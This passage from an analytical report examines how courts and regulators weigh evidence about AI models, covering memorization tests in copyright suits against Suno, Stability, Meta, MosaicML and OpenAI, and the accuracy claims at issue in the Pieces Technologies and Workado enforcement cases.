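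In July 2026 the Munich court also ruled against Suno, whose product generates songs from written prompts, and again inferred memorization from output produced by GEMA's own prompts. That inference requires more care with music. Suno lets users supply lyrics, and when a tester does so, only the melody and other musical features of the output can be evidence of memorization. Popular songs also share many chord sequences and short melodic figures, so a resemblance can arise by chance more easily than a match of fifty tokens can. The best control would be to use similar prompts for songs released after the model's training and see how closely the output resembles those songs.

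### London: a fact that nobody disputed

A week before the OpenAI decision, the High Court in London reached a seemingly opposite result. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which used millions of photographs from Getty's websites to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not prove that any training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

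Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that claim. She accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy, but held that a model that has never stored the works is not one. Getty had argued that a model could be an infringing copy simply because its developer copied the photographs while making it, and had not claimed that the model stored them. So the judge did not have to weigh competing memorization tests, and her statement that the model stores no copies rests on a point both parties accepted.

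The concession is probably true of nearly all the photographs, but not of everything in Stable Diffusion's training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 images that appeared most often in an early version's training data and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption. They recovered about a hundred close copies, or 0.03 percent of the images. Early versions also produced pictures with Getty's watermarks, and Getty won a small part of its trademark claim over them. A developer that cites the English ruling as proof that image models cannot memorize would be treating a concession in one lawsuit as a general fact.

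### Which disagreements are about facts

The Munich and London rulings conflict less than they appear to. The German judges had output that matched the songs and a defendant that denied storing them, whereas no one claimed before the English judge that the model stored the works. If someone proved to an English court that a model could reproduce a whole song, her reasoning would allow the court to find that the model contained a copy. A German court would presumably reject a claim about a photograph that no one could get a model to reproduce.

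The courts differ on the law, most clearly on how short a copied fragment can be and still matter. Europe's highest court held in *Infopaq* (2009) that an extract of eleven words can be a reproduction if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. The roughly 37 words that the plaintiffs' expert got from Llama might be enough in Munich, although Chhabria thought them irrelevant to the market for a novel. A more thorough test would help establish how much Llama had memorized, but it would not settle this legal disagreement. No court has examined the extent of Llama's memorization in as much detail as Cooper and colleagues did.

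A developer's failure to extract a text from its model is therefore useful evidence in some of these disputes and nearly useless in others. In an American fair use case, it can show that users are unlikely to read a book through the model. In a German case about whether the model stores a work, the claimant needs only one prompt that reproduces it, and any number of failures by the developer with other prompts would not refute that.

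### Mosaic: a language model as the grader

In the cases so far, the main worry was that a developer's test might miss memorized text. In *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, the AI companies instead object that the authors' expert found memorization with an unreliable method. The case began when authors sued MosaicML and its owner, Databricks. The *Order Granting Leave to Amend* (2025) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that five authors alleged MosaicML had trained its MPT models on a dataset containing their books. MosaicML has admitted downloading the Books3 collection, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

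The authors' expert used a language model to judge whether the defendants' model had memorized the authors' work. According to Mealey's *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026), the defendants argue that this does not make him an expert, that he prompted ChatGPT and parroted its answers, and that the limitations of language models make those answers a poor basis for an opinion. The authors reply, according to Mealey's *Authors* (2026), that he is an expert in how language models are trained and used, that he easily clears a low bar for admissibility, and that using a language model for testing is no reason to exclude him.

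Judge Charles Breyer has not ruled. He had planned to hear the dispute on October 30, 2026, together with both sides' motions for judgment, but has moved the hearing to December 18.

The defendants' objection to parroting is fair if the expert cannot explain why the grader's answers are trustworthy and is only passing them on. But their broader argument about the limits of language models goes too far. AI companies routinely use one model to grade another's answers, often because a test has more answers than people could read. If a court held that such grading is inherently unreliable, it would have reason to reject many developer-run evaluations too.

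The authors seem to understate their burden under the amended Rule 702 as the side offering expert testimony. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Breyer, held in *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025) that there is no presumption in favor of admitting such testimony. General acceptance of language models as graders would count in the authors' favor under *Daubert*, but it would not show that this grader can recognize memorized text.

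There is some evidence that models grade well on other tasks. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that model graders could favor longer answers, or whichever answer came first. Choosing the better answer is quite different from deciding whether a passage came from a particular novel, however, and 80 percent agreement may be too low when memorized passages are rare.

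Suppose an expert collects 1,000 outputs, of which 10 contain memorized text. The grader catches 9 of those 10, but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50. So only about 15 percent of the 59 flagged outputs contain memorized text. A jury that heard just "the grader catches 90 percent of memorized passages" would be misled.

The grader can also have memorized the book. If someone asks ChatGPT whether a passage resembles a famous author's work, it may recognize the characters or the subject and answer yes, even if the tested model didn't copy a sentence. The wording of the question can also bias the answer, and a second run may give a different one. An expert could check for these problems by mixing the real outputs with outputs about books the tested model never saw, without telling the grader which are which, and repeating the grading. The share of unseen books that the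 grader flags would give the method a known error rate. People who know the books could also grade a sample by hand.

Much depends on what the expert asked the grader to find. According to the authors, his opinion is that the model memorizes their "styles and works." Ordinary software can find word-for-word copying by comparing two texts, without using ChatGPT. A language model is more useful for finding loose paraphrase or borrowed plots and characters, which copyright can also protect. It could also grade similarity of style, but the model being tested may write like an author because it learned general habits, without storing any passage. Chhabria's point that no one owns a style would also apply.

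### Whether the same standard binds both sides

Rule 702 applies equally to a company defending its model and an author attacking it. In an earlier copyright case over a legal search tool that used AI, Thomson Reuters and Ross Intelligence filed six motions to exclude expert testimony. For each one, Judge Stephanos Bibas (2023) asked in *Memorandum Opinion* whether the expert was qualified, whether the method was reliable and whether the testimony was a reasonable fit for the case.

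Authors' experts sometimes lose such disputes. In October 2026, Judge Sidney Stein struck a supplemental report by an expert for the authors in the copyright litigation against OpenAI and barred them from relying on a study of market dilution, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). Chhabria had found no evidence for the market dilution theory in *Kadrey*. The authors' lawyers in *Mosaic* had filed a notice with Breyer about the same disputed paper, according to *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these suits.

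The same standard still requires different evidence from each side, because each is prone to a different mistake. An author who claims to have found memorization has to rule out false positives by showing that the method seldom finds it in books the model never saw. A developer that reports finding none needs a positive control to rule out false negatives. Chhabria described no such control in the test by Meta's expert. The authors did not press the point successfully, and their own expert's results gave the judge little reason to raise it.

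Limited access to a model can justify some leniency about which method a plaintiff uses, but not about whether the method works. An outsider who can reach a model only through a chat window may have to rely on cruder comparisons. That justification is weaker in *Mosaic* because MosaicML published the weights of its MPT models. Experts for both sides could test those models for verbatim memorization by probabilistic extraction, using books published after the models were trained as a control.

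## The OpenAI news litigation: several regurgitation rates for one question

OpenAI has not released the models behind ChatGPT, so the news publishers suing it in New York could not download and test them themselves, as the experts in *Mosaic* can, and had to get most of their evidence through the company. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The publishers of the *Daily News* and several other newspapers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and the digital media company Ziff Davis brought similar suits. Judge Sidney Stein is handling these cases together with those of book authors as *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence before trial.

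In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide fair use and related claims without a trial. By then their experts had measured regurgitation in several ways, with results ranging from zero to a few percent.

### The tests in the September filings

OpenAI's lawyers summarized the tests, including the publishers' tests, in Defendants' *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The publishers might have described their tests differently. "Works" here means the articles named in the suits.

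| Test | Run by | What the expert tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of chat logs | OpenAI's expert | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim instances (0.00012%) |
| Searches of chat logs | Publishers' experts | Several separate analyses | 0.000002% to 0.00011% |
| Prompts about articles | OpenAI's expert | 710 random works, over 68,000 outputs | No regurgitation |
| Adversarial prompts | OpenAI's expert | 19 works, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
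| Large-scale extraction | Publishers' experts | Over 250 million prompts | Some text from under 2.6% of works |

In the last test, experts for the *Times*, the *Daily News* and Ziff Davis had access to GPT models that the public cannot use. They also used settings available only through the API, the interface for software developers. When they got any of an article's text, it was less than 4.4 percent of the article on average. For an 800-word article, 4.4 percent is about 35 words, close to the length of one passage in the standard extraction test.

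A single model could produce all of these results. Suppose it has memorized 35 words from the middle of an 800-word article. Hardly any users ask about that article, so a search of chat logs finds nothing. An expert who asks what the article reported gets a summary in different words, but one who types the sentence just before the memorized passage may get all 35 words. The log search measures regurgitation as a share of conversations, the 710-work study measures it as a share of works under one kind of prompt, and the adversarial study measures it as a share of text.

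The gap between the 710-work study and the publishers' extraction tests is too large to be due to chance. If the study's prompts could have drawn text from even 2 percent of works, OpenAI's expert should have found about 14 of them, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a million. The publishers' experts found more because they used different prompts, models and settings.

### What 24 in 20 million measures

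A rate of 0.00012 percent is one instance in about 830,000 conversations, or 12,000 in every 10 billion. Because the rate was estimated from a sample, it has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7,700 to 17,900 per 10 billion. OpenAI's web page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, reports over a billion users a week. If each of them had one conversation a week, this rate would mean about 1,200 instances a week, although newer models may behave differently from those in the logs.

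The percentage helps show what people mostly do with ChatGPT, but it is less useful for measuring harm because the denominator includes conversations unrelated to news, such as recipe and homework questions. If people started using ChatGPT to write code and the total number of conversations doubled, the rate would halve even if ChatGPT reproduced just as many articles. For some purposes, a better denominator would be the conversations in which someone was looking for a news story. If, hypothetically, those were one in 1,000, the rate among them could be as high as 24 in 20,000, or 0.12 percent.

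The publishers' own rates need the same care. The Times and the *Daily News* reported 0.00011 percent, which would be 22 instances in 20 million conversations. The Intercept reported 0.000002 percent, which would be only 0.4 of an instance in the same number, so its expert must have searched a larger set of logs or counted something else. Two instances in about 100 million conversations would produce that rate.

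The Times had a strong incentive to find more instances of regurgitation than OpenAI did, but it seems to have found about as many, which counts in OpenAI's favor. But if both experts searched the same 20 million conversations, their agreement supports only the accuracy of the search, because any flaw in the sample would affect both results. The DNA laboratories that ran the same program on identical input files had the same problem.

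The defendants' 24 and the publishers' 22 may not equal the number of conversations that copied an article. A search for exact wording misses a passage with one changed word. It can also overcount, because a 29-word match might be a senator's statement that dozens of newspapers quoted. The longest matches the defendants mention are 29 and 43 words.

### What no regurgitation in 710 works leaves open

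*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. OpenAI's expert tested only 710, but he chose them at random, so the sample can still bound the regurgitation rate for all the works. If a share q of all the works would be regurgitated under his prompts, the chance that a random sample of 710 includes none of them is (1 − q)⁷¹⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when q is about 3/710, or 0.42 percent, which is the upper 95 percent confidence bound on q. Applied to 10.8 million works, that bound is about 46,000 articles.

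The 68,000 outputs do not make the bound tighter. Dividing 3 by 68,000 gives 0.0044 percent, or fewer than 500 works, but that calculation assumes each output concerned a different article. There were about 96 outputs per article, and outputs about one article provide very little information about another.

Repeated outputs help catch articles that appear only occasionally. If an article had a 1 percent chance of appearing in each output, 96 outputs would catch it 62 percent of the time. Allowing for missed articles raises the bound from 46,000 works to about 74,000. If the chance per output were 0.1 percent, the study would catch only 9 percent of such articles, and as many as 500,000 could exist without the expert finding any. These figures assume that he divided his outputs evenly among the works and used one model. He tested several, so each model had fewer chances to reproduce a given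 article.

These calculations do not account for articles that the model would have reproduced under a different prompt. A request to summarize a story will rarely produce verbatim text, even if the model has memorized the whole story. The prompts therefore matter more than the number of outputs, but the defendants' summary does not include them. It also does not mention a positive control, although the Times had supplied an obvious one in Exhibit J to its complaint, a set of outputs in which ChatGPT had copied Times articles.

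The adversarial study used much stronger prompts, about 495 per article, but tested only 19 articles. An average of 2.3 percent could mean that every article yielded 2.3 percent of its text, or that one yielded 44 percent and the other 18 nothing. The difference matters to the owner of that one article. The expert also took one article from each of the 19 outlets, so a small site counts as much as the Times, which has millions of articles. Even if the 19 were a random sample of all the works and the model had reproduced none of them at length, the upper bound on the share of works it might reproduce at length would be about 15 percent.

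OpenAI's lawyers call the publishers' tests extreme, but 250 million prompts spread evenly over 10.8 million works is about 23 per article. OpenAI's own expert used about 20 times as many on each of his 19 articles. An 800-word article contains about 21 stretches of 50 tokens, so 23 prompts would be roughly enough to try each stretch once. The publishers' experts may have concentrated on fewer works, however. OpenAI has a stronger objection to the use of non-public models, because readers can't use those to avoid a subscription.

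### Who controlled the chat logs

OpenAI held all the logs and carried out most of the steps that produced the sample. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish the company for how it handled those steps (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Much of what is public about the process comes from that motion. The publishers have a strong incentive to describe OpenAI's conduct in the worst light, and redactions hide much of the testimony they cite.

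They had asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 through November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost, and they accepted its offer of 20 million but reserved the right to ask for more. The smaller sample matters little for estimating the overall rate. At the same rate, 120 million conversations would have contained about 144 instances, reducing the margin of error from about 40 percent to about 16. But the smaller sample does matter for a small publisher such as The Intercept, whose articles might appear verbatim once in tens of millions of conversations.

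A bigger difficulty is that the sample could include only conversations OpenAI still had, and deleted ones cannot be recovered. The news plaintiffs allege that after the Times sued, OpenAI destroyed billions of ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted or chosen not to save, along with virtually all its API logs. They also allege that it compressed tens of billions more, "rendering them unsearchable." The complaint about compression is overstated, since OpenAI drew the 20 million conversations in the sample from compressed storage, at some expense.

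Deleted conversations bias the rate only if they differ from the ones that remain, and the judges have taken that possibility seriously. The Southern District of New York's *Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), an order on sampling, records the court's hypothetical that people who use ChatGPT to bypass a paywall might delete the evidence. Wang had ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025 to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. When OpenAI challenged the order, Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That inference is a reason to save the logs, but it doesn't establish what was in them.

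OpenAI says it was protecting users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and had chosen to delete their chats. In October 2025, the parties agreed to end its continuing duty under the order, in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The court has not decided whether OpenAI obeyed the order while it was in force. The publishers say it took no steps to comply, and at a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was still an "ongoing issue" about compliance.

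Some conversations disappeared after the parties had selected them. The publishers say OpenAI replaced over a million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what OpenAI called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10 percent of the sample and "over two million logs," but their figures add up to about 1.7 million, or just under 9 percent.

Replacements on that scale could not turn a tiny rate into a large one. If all the missing conversations had contained regurgitated text ten times as often as the rest, restoring them would have raised the count from 24 to about 42. The API logs are a more serious gap, because they record use through other companies' software, which no sample of ChatGPT conversations can represent.

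The publishers also allege that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. Text that ChatGPT copies from a page it has just opened is central to the publishers' separate claims about web browsing, though it is not evidence of memorization.

OpenAI then resisted handing over all 20 million. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) asked to discuss limiting the logs to relevant ones. That would have protected users, but the sample would then have depended on what OpenAI considered relevant, and nobody can calculate a rate from the relevant conversations alone. Wang ordered the company to produce the whole sample on November 7, 2025, and refused to reconsider in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein upheld her order in January.

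The version OpenAI produced in December had more than 19 billion redactions, nearly 1,000 per conversation. An AI tool made the redactions, which OpenAI called "intentionally robust." Wang called the data "unusable." OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on January 22, 2026, a week before the period for gathering factual evidence ended. The news plaintiffs say this version still blacks out names and the plaintiffs' web addresses.

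Such gaps matter for a search that looks for exact wording, because news stories are full of names and each redacted name can break a matching passage into pieces too short for the search to count. An expert could measure the effect by planting passages from known articles in a copy of the logs, running the redaction tool and then the search, and counting how many it found. If the search found half of them, the best estimate would be 48 instances instead of 24. That would still be a tiny share of 20 million, but the search's error rate would be known.

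OpenAI has had trouble getting evidence too. In March 2026 it asked Wang for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The request was reasonable, since striking examples are weaker evidence if they were the best of ten thousand attempts rather than ten.

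### Project Giraffe and the logs from before the filter

The publishers' most serious allegation is that OpenAI had already searched for regurgitation itself. They say that an internal project called Giraffe built tools to find it and a filter to block it. By June 2023, before any of the publishers had sued, the project had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations and removed identifying details from them. It also had another set of 10 million.

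OpenAI's lawyers and its main technical witness, Vincent Monaco, had told the court otherwise. In May 2025 Monaco declared that the company's infrastructure had no mechanism to search a large set of output logs for specific content. A month later an OpenAI lawyer said that the chats were "not something that can be searched." Wang ordered Monaco to testify again after finding that he had been poorly prepared and that OpenAI's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. According to the publishers, he admitted when he testified again in April 2026 that OpenAI could search such sets and had already done so.

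OpenAI told Wang that the Giraffe analysis addressed a question different from the publishers' but closely related to it. It also said that it could not search all its outputs for any training data. A prepared set of 78 million conversations is much easier to search than tens of billions in compressed storage, but it would have been highly relevant to the parties' dispute over whether to use a sample of 20 million or 120 million. OpenAI later said that this set had been available for inspection since April 2025, which the publishers found hard to reconcile with OpenAI's long fight against producing the set.

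In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs generated before it introduced a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These appear to be the two Giraffe sets combined. OpenAI had objected that the logs were not representative. They are probably not representative of current ChatGPT use, but they are better evidence of what the early models had memorized, because a filter hides memorized text without removing it from the model. At the rate in the 20 million sample, the 88 million logs should contain about 106 instances of regurgitation. A much higher count would suggest that the filter kept the later rate low, though the models and their users also changed.

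Giraffe's own results may be more informative than any of the experts' studies. Engineers who want to stop regurgitation have a reason to find it, and some of their work began before the lawsuits. If the publishers offered those results at trial, the hearsay rule would probably not exclude them, since they would be statements by an opposing party's employees. The public version of the motion redacts the evaluations' findings. Wang denied the publishers' request for evaluations made after the suits began, but left them free to ask again.

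### The sanctions motion

The news plaintiffs want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose, while letting the plaintiffs keep using them for limited purposes. They also want him to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly, and to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise. They want the jury told of these findings and OpenAI ordered to pay legal fees.

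OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case," according to *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026). It said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American history. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company also called its conduct routine in heavily litigated cases.

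The requested finding about regurgitation goes much further than the evidence. The publishers' own experts found no more than about one instance per 900,000 conversations, and nobody knows whether the deleted conversations differed. When electronic evidence is lost, federal rules let a judge do only what is needed to cure the harm, unless the party that lost it intended to keep it from the other side. Without proof of such intent, a proportionate remedy might let OpenAI cite the 24 instances only to describe the ChatGPT conversations it kept, and let the publishers tell the jury what is missing.

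Even if the court imposes no sanction, the dispute makes it harder for OpenAI to win without a trial. A judge can grant summary judgment only if no important fact is genuinely in dispute, so OpenAI's lawyers call the log results undisputed. The publishers seem to dispute the sample behind the count of 24 more than the count itself.

### Realistic use or retained text

OpenAI wants Stein to judge its models by what people get from them in practice. The defendants write that nobody uses ChatGPT to reproduce old news articles, that OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests, and that no ordinary user would think of the adversarial prompts. On this view, the chat logs are the best evidence, and the extraction tests show what happens when someone misuses the product.

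*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) makes a more general version of this argument, that whether a use is transformative depends on "outputs under realistic conditions." Sag, a law professor at Emory University, has long written about technologies that copy works to analyze them. He reasons that such copying is fair if it does not deliver the author's expression to a new audience and causes no significant market harm. His brief formally supports neither side, but it is one of 20 that OpenAI quoted publicly in support of fair use.

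The publishers also want to know what the models retain. In its first requests for documents, the Times asked to what extent its articles reside in, or "exist" in any form within, the GPT models. The argument for testing this directly is that models memorize text during training, before any user types a prompt, and that refusals and filters can block regurgitation but leave the memorized text in place. American copyright law also defines a copy partly by whether someone can get the work out of it, with the help of a machine if necessary, and not by how often anyone does.

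That definition helps the publishers show that a model contains copies, but fair use can excuse a copy. For fair use, tests under realistic conditions seem the better guide in principle, because an article that no reader can get from ChatGPT does not replace a subscription. But realistic conditions vary between users. Someone trying to read a paywalled story is also a real user, and a more patient one than average. A business that uses the model through the API may not have ChatGPT's safeguards.

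The case law partly supports each side. In *Kadrey*, the judge relied on the most that adversarial prompts could extract. In the Google book-search case, the appeals court whose decisions bind Stein considered the most that a determined searcher could piece together. Both courts ruled for the technology company. If Stein also looks at the worst case, OpenAI's 19-article study and the publishers' extraction tests matter more than the 24 instances, and OpenAI could still win on them. Less than 4.4 percent of an article is a poor substitute for the article, unless the average includes some articles that were reproduced nearly whole.

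The federal government has asked the court to consider training separately from outputs and to treat training alone as highly transformative, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. If the court agrees, the regurgitation tests would matter little to the training claim. They would still matter to the claims about outputs, for which the chat logs are the natural evidence.

Stein may decide those claims separately. The publishers' motion covers only training, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). In November he gave the publishers until the 25th to seek summary judgment on outputs and web browsing, with OpenAI's opposition due on December 11 and any reply on December 18, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he also accepted 56 briefs from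 outsiders on November 6.

He does not appear to have ruled yet on sanctions, fair use or the two sides' motions to exclude each other's experts. The only expert report he has struck is the authors' supplemental report on market dilution. OpenAI had complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers paid for the underlying study without disclosing it, and the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion. In September, Axios expected him to decide within months whether any of the case should go to trial in 2027 (*Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026).

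## Pieces and Workado: advertised accuracy before consumer-protection authorities

In the OpenAI litigation, experts measured regurgitation after the lawsuits had begun, and each side could emphasize the rate that helped its case. By contrast, a company that advertises an accuracy rate in the United States needs adequate evidence before it publishes the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive advertising, applies this rule to AI products as it does to any others. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

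### A reasonable basis, held in advance

The rule comes from a 1972 decision about Pfizer's advertising for a sunburn treatment. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law journal article on the decision, recounts the FTC's warning that a claim made without a "reasonable basis" breaks the law whether or not it is true. The FTC explained in a later policy statement that people who read an objective claim assume the company has grounds for it, and would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had none. A company that advertises its chatbot as 95 percent accurate based on a guess has therefore misled customers about its evidence, even if the guess is right.

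The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. A modest in-house test might be enough for software that recommends films, but probably not for software that summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff, where an error could lead to the wrong treatment. The cost factor gives small companies some protection, but a company that cannot afford to prove a strong claim can usually make a weaker one.

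A company must have at least the evidence its advertisement mentions. If the advertisement says "tests prove," the company must have tests that prove the claim. An exact figure such as 98.3 percent arguably creates the same obligation, because nobody could arrive at it without measuring something. The company must also be able to support what the advertisement reasonably implies. If customers would take "refuses 99 percent" to cover disguised requests as well as blunt ones, a test of blunt requests is not enough.

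For technical claims, FTC orders often require "competent and reliable scientific evidence." That means tests or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The definition overlaps with the Daubert factors but does not require independence, so a company's own staff can run the tests.

Evidence that a company gathers after making the claim has only limited uses. The FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case, how broad an order should be, or whether an apparent weakness in the earlier evidence mattered in practice. The company cannot use it to replace support that was inadequate from the start. The FTC's rule is stricter about timing than Judge Kozinski's approach to research done for litigation, since even a flawless later test cannot give a company grounds it lacked when it made the claim.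 (If the FTC charges that a claim is false, and not merely unsupported, the date of the evidence does not matter.)

### Pieces Technologies: one severe error per 100,000 what?

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that reads hospital records and drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that the model made up. In a September 2024 press release, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton said that at least four major Texas hospitals were using the company's products. He alleged that its accuracy metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals.

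The Texas attorney general did not announce an error rate of his own or explain how Pieces defined a severe hallucination, what unit its rate per 100,000 used, or who had looked for the errors. The company also advertised a "critical" hallucination rate of less than 0.001 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. That equals the advertised rate for severe hallucinations, less than 1 per 100,000, so a hospital might have wondered whether "critical" and "severe" meant the same thing.

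Counting severe errors separately makes sense. Reiter (2025) points out in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* that a summary which wrongly reports that a patient's wife is vomiting will probably not affect the patient's care. A system that makes more mistakes overall may be the better choice if fewer of them are dangerous. But the rate of severe errors depends on which errors the company counts as severe, and it is lower than the total error rate unless every error is severe. A hallucination rate also leaves out omissions, such as failing to mention an allergy.

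The choice of denominator can make an even larger difference. Suppose doctors check 1,000 summaries of 20 sentences each against the patients' charts. They find 80 false sentences, spread over 50 of the summaries. Two of the false sentences, in different summaries, could have led to serious harm.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Advertised rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with any false sentence | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
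| False sentences, per sentence | 80 / 20,000 | 0.4% |
| Severe errors, per summary | 2 / 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Severe errors, per sentence | 2 / 20,000 | 0.01% |

All four rates are correct, and the highest is 500 times the lowest. If the sentences average 15 words, the company could also advertise fewer than one severe error per 100,000 words. The figure Paxton quoted has no unit, so Pieces may or may not have counted words. A hospital deciding how carefully its doctors must check each draft would want the 5 percent and 0.2 percent rates, because doctors read whole summaries.

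For Pieces, it would have mattered whether the error rate was per summary or per sentence. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company had recently announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 errors, while one per 100,000 sentences would mean about 1,080 if each summary had 20 sentences.

The unit also determines how hard the claim is to prove. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. If the claim were about sentences instead, 15,000 summaries might be enough, although errors in the same summary are not independent. A company with a smaller budget could check 3,000 summaries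 and advertise a rate below 1 in 1,000 if it found no severe errors.

A company could save work by having software search for the errors, but then the measured rate would depend on how many the software misses. If it catches one in ten severe errors, a measured rate of 1 per 100,000 means a true rate of 1 per 10,000. Counting only the errors that doctors report would leave out any they overlooked. The FBI's figure of one fingerprint mistake in 11 million has the same weakness.

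Pieces settled through an "assurance of voluntary compliance," an agreement under Texas's law on deceptive trade practices. If Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result. It must also tell customers about its products' known limitations and the misuses that could harm patients, so that hospital staff understand how far to rely on the summaries. The agreement lasts five years.

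The company told the HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on medical privacy, that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that the company also complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which carried no financial penalty. The settlement did not establish the true error rate. Its disclosure terms are still useful to buyers, who can work out what a rate covers once the company discloses how it defined and calculated it.

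### Workado: a detector tested on research abstracts

Workado's claim is easier to check because someone else had published the test results. The Arizona company, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI model had written a text. From 2023 to 2024 it charged $49 a month for unlimited use. On its website, the company claimed 98.3 percent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

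According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Two Norwegian students had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Sivesind and Winje's thesis, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, reported that this version classified 98.2 percent of abstracts correctly, almost exactly the rate Workado advertised. It caught 99.7 percent of the abstracts ChatGPT had written.

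The students also tested the model on other kinds of text and published the results. Its best overall accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5 percent, and it caught only 53.2 percent of the AI-written items. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it cited 53.2 percent as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss."

That comparison is unfair to the detector, because a coin toss would catch half of the AI-written texts only by also wrongly flagging half of the human ones. If the 74.5 and 53.2 percent figures come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector must have cleared 95.8 percent of the human texts, because 74.5 is the average of 53.2 and 95.8. It would then have wrongly flagged about 4 percent of them, compared with about 3 percent of the human-written abstracts. Nearly all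 of the drop in accuracy would come from AI text that the detector missed.

The likely explanation is that the model had learned what distinguishes ChatGPT's abstracts from researchers' abstracts. Abstracts follow a fairly fixed format, and the signs that a machine wrote one may not appear in a blog post. A different AI model may also have written the machine-generated test items. The students' other dataset contained Wikipedia introductions by people and by GPT-3, an older model than ChatGPT. If those were the non-academic texts, both the kind of writing and the AI model that produced it differed from those in the detector's training data. The students had also published a detector trained on both datasets, which did very well on the Wikipedia introductions, but Workado used the one trained only on abstracts.

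Another difference is that the students scored whole abstracts, while Workado's tool highlighted individual sentences in red, orange or green. A single sentence contains much less evidence about who wrote it, so the 98.3 percent figure might not have held for those highlights even if every customer had pasted in research abstracts. The students' test was sound for its own purpose, but Workado's use of it lacked what forensic scientists call validity as applied.

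Which error rate matters depends on the customer. A marketer checking whether other detectors will flag AI-written copy needs a tool that catches such copy, so the relevant figure is the share it catches, 53 percent. A teacher also has to worry about false accusations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and the detector performs as it appears to have done on general text. It catches 53 of the 100 but also flags about 38 of the 900 human-written essays, so roughly four in ten accusations are wrong. Neither customer could have worked out the figure they needed from "98.3 percent accuracy," even if that number had been right.

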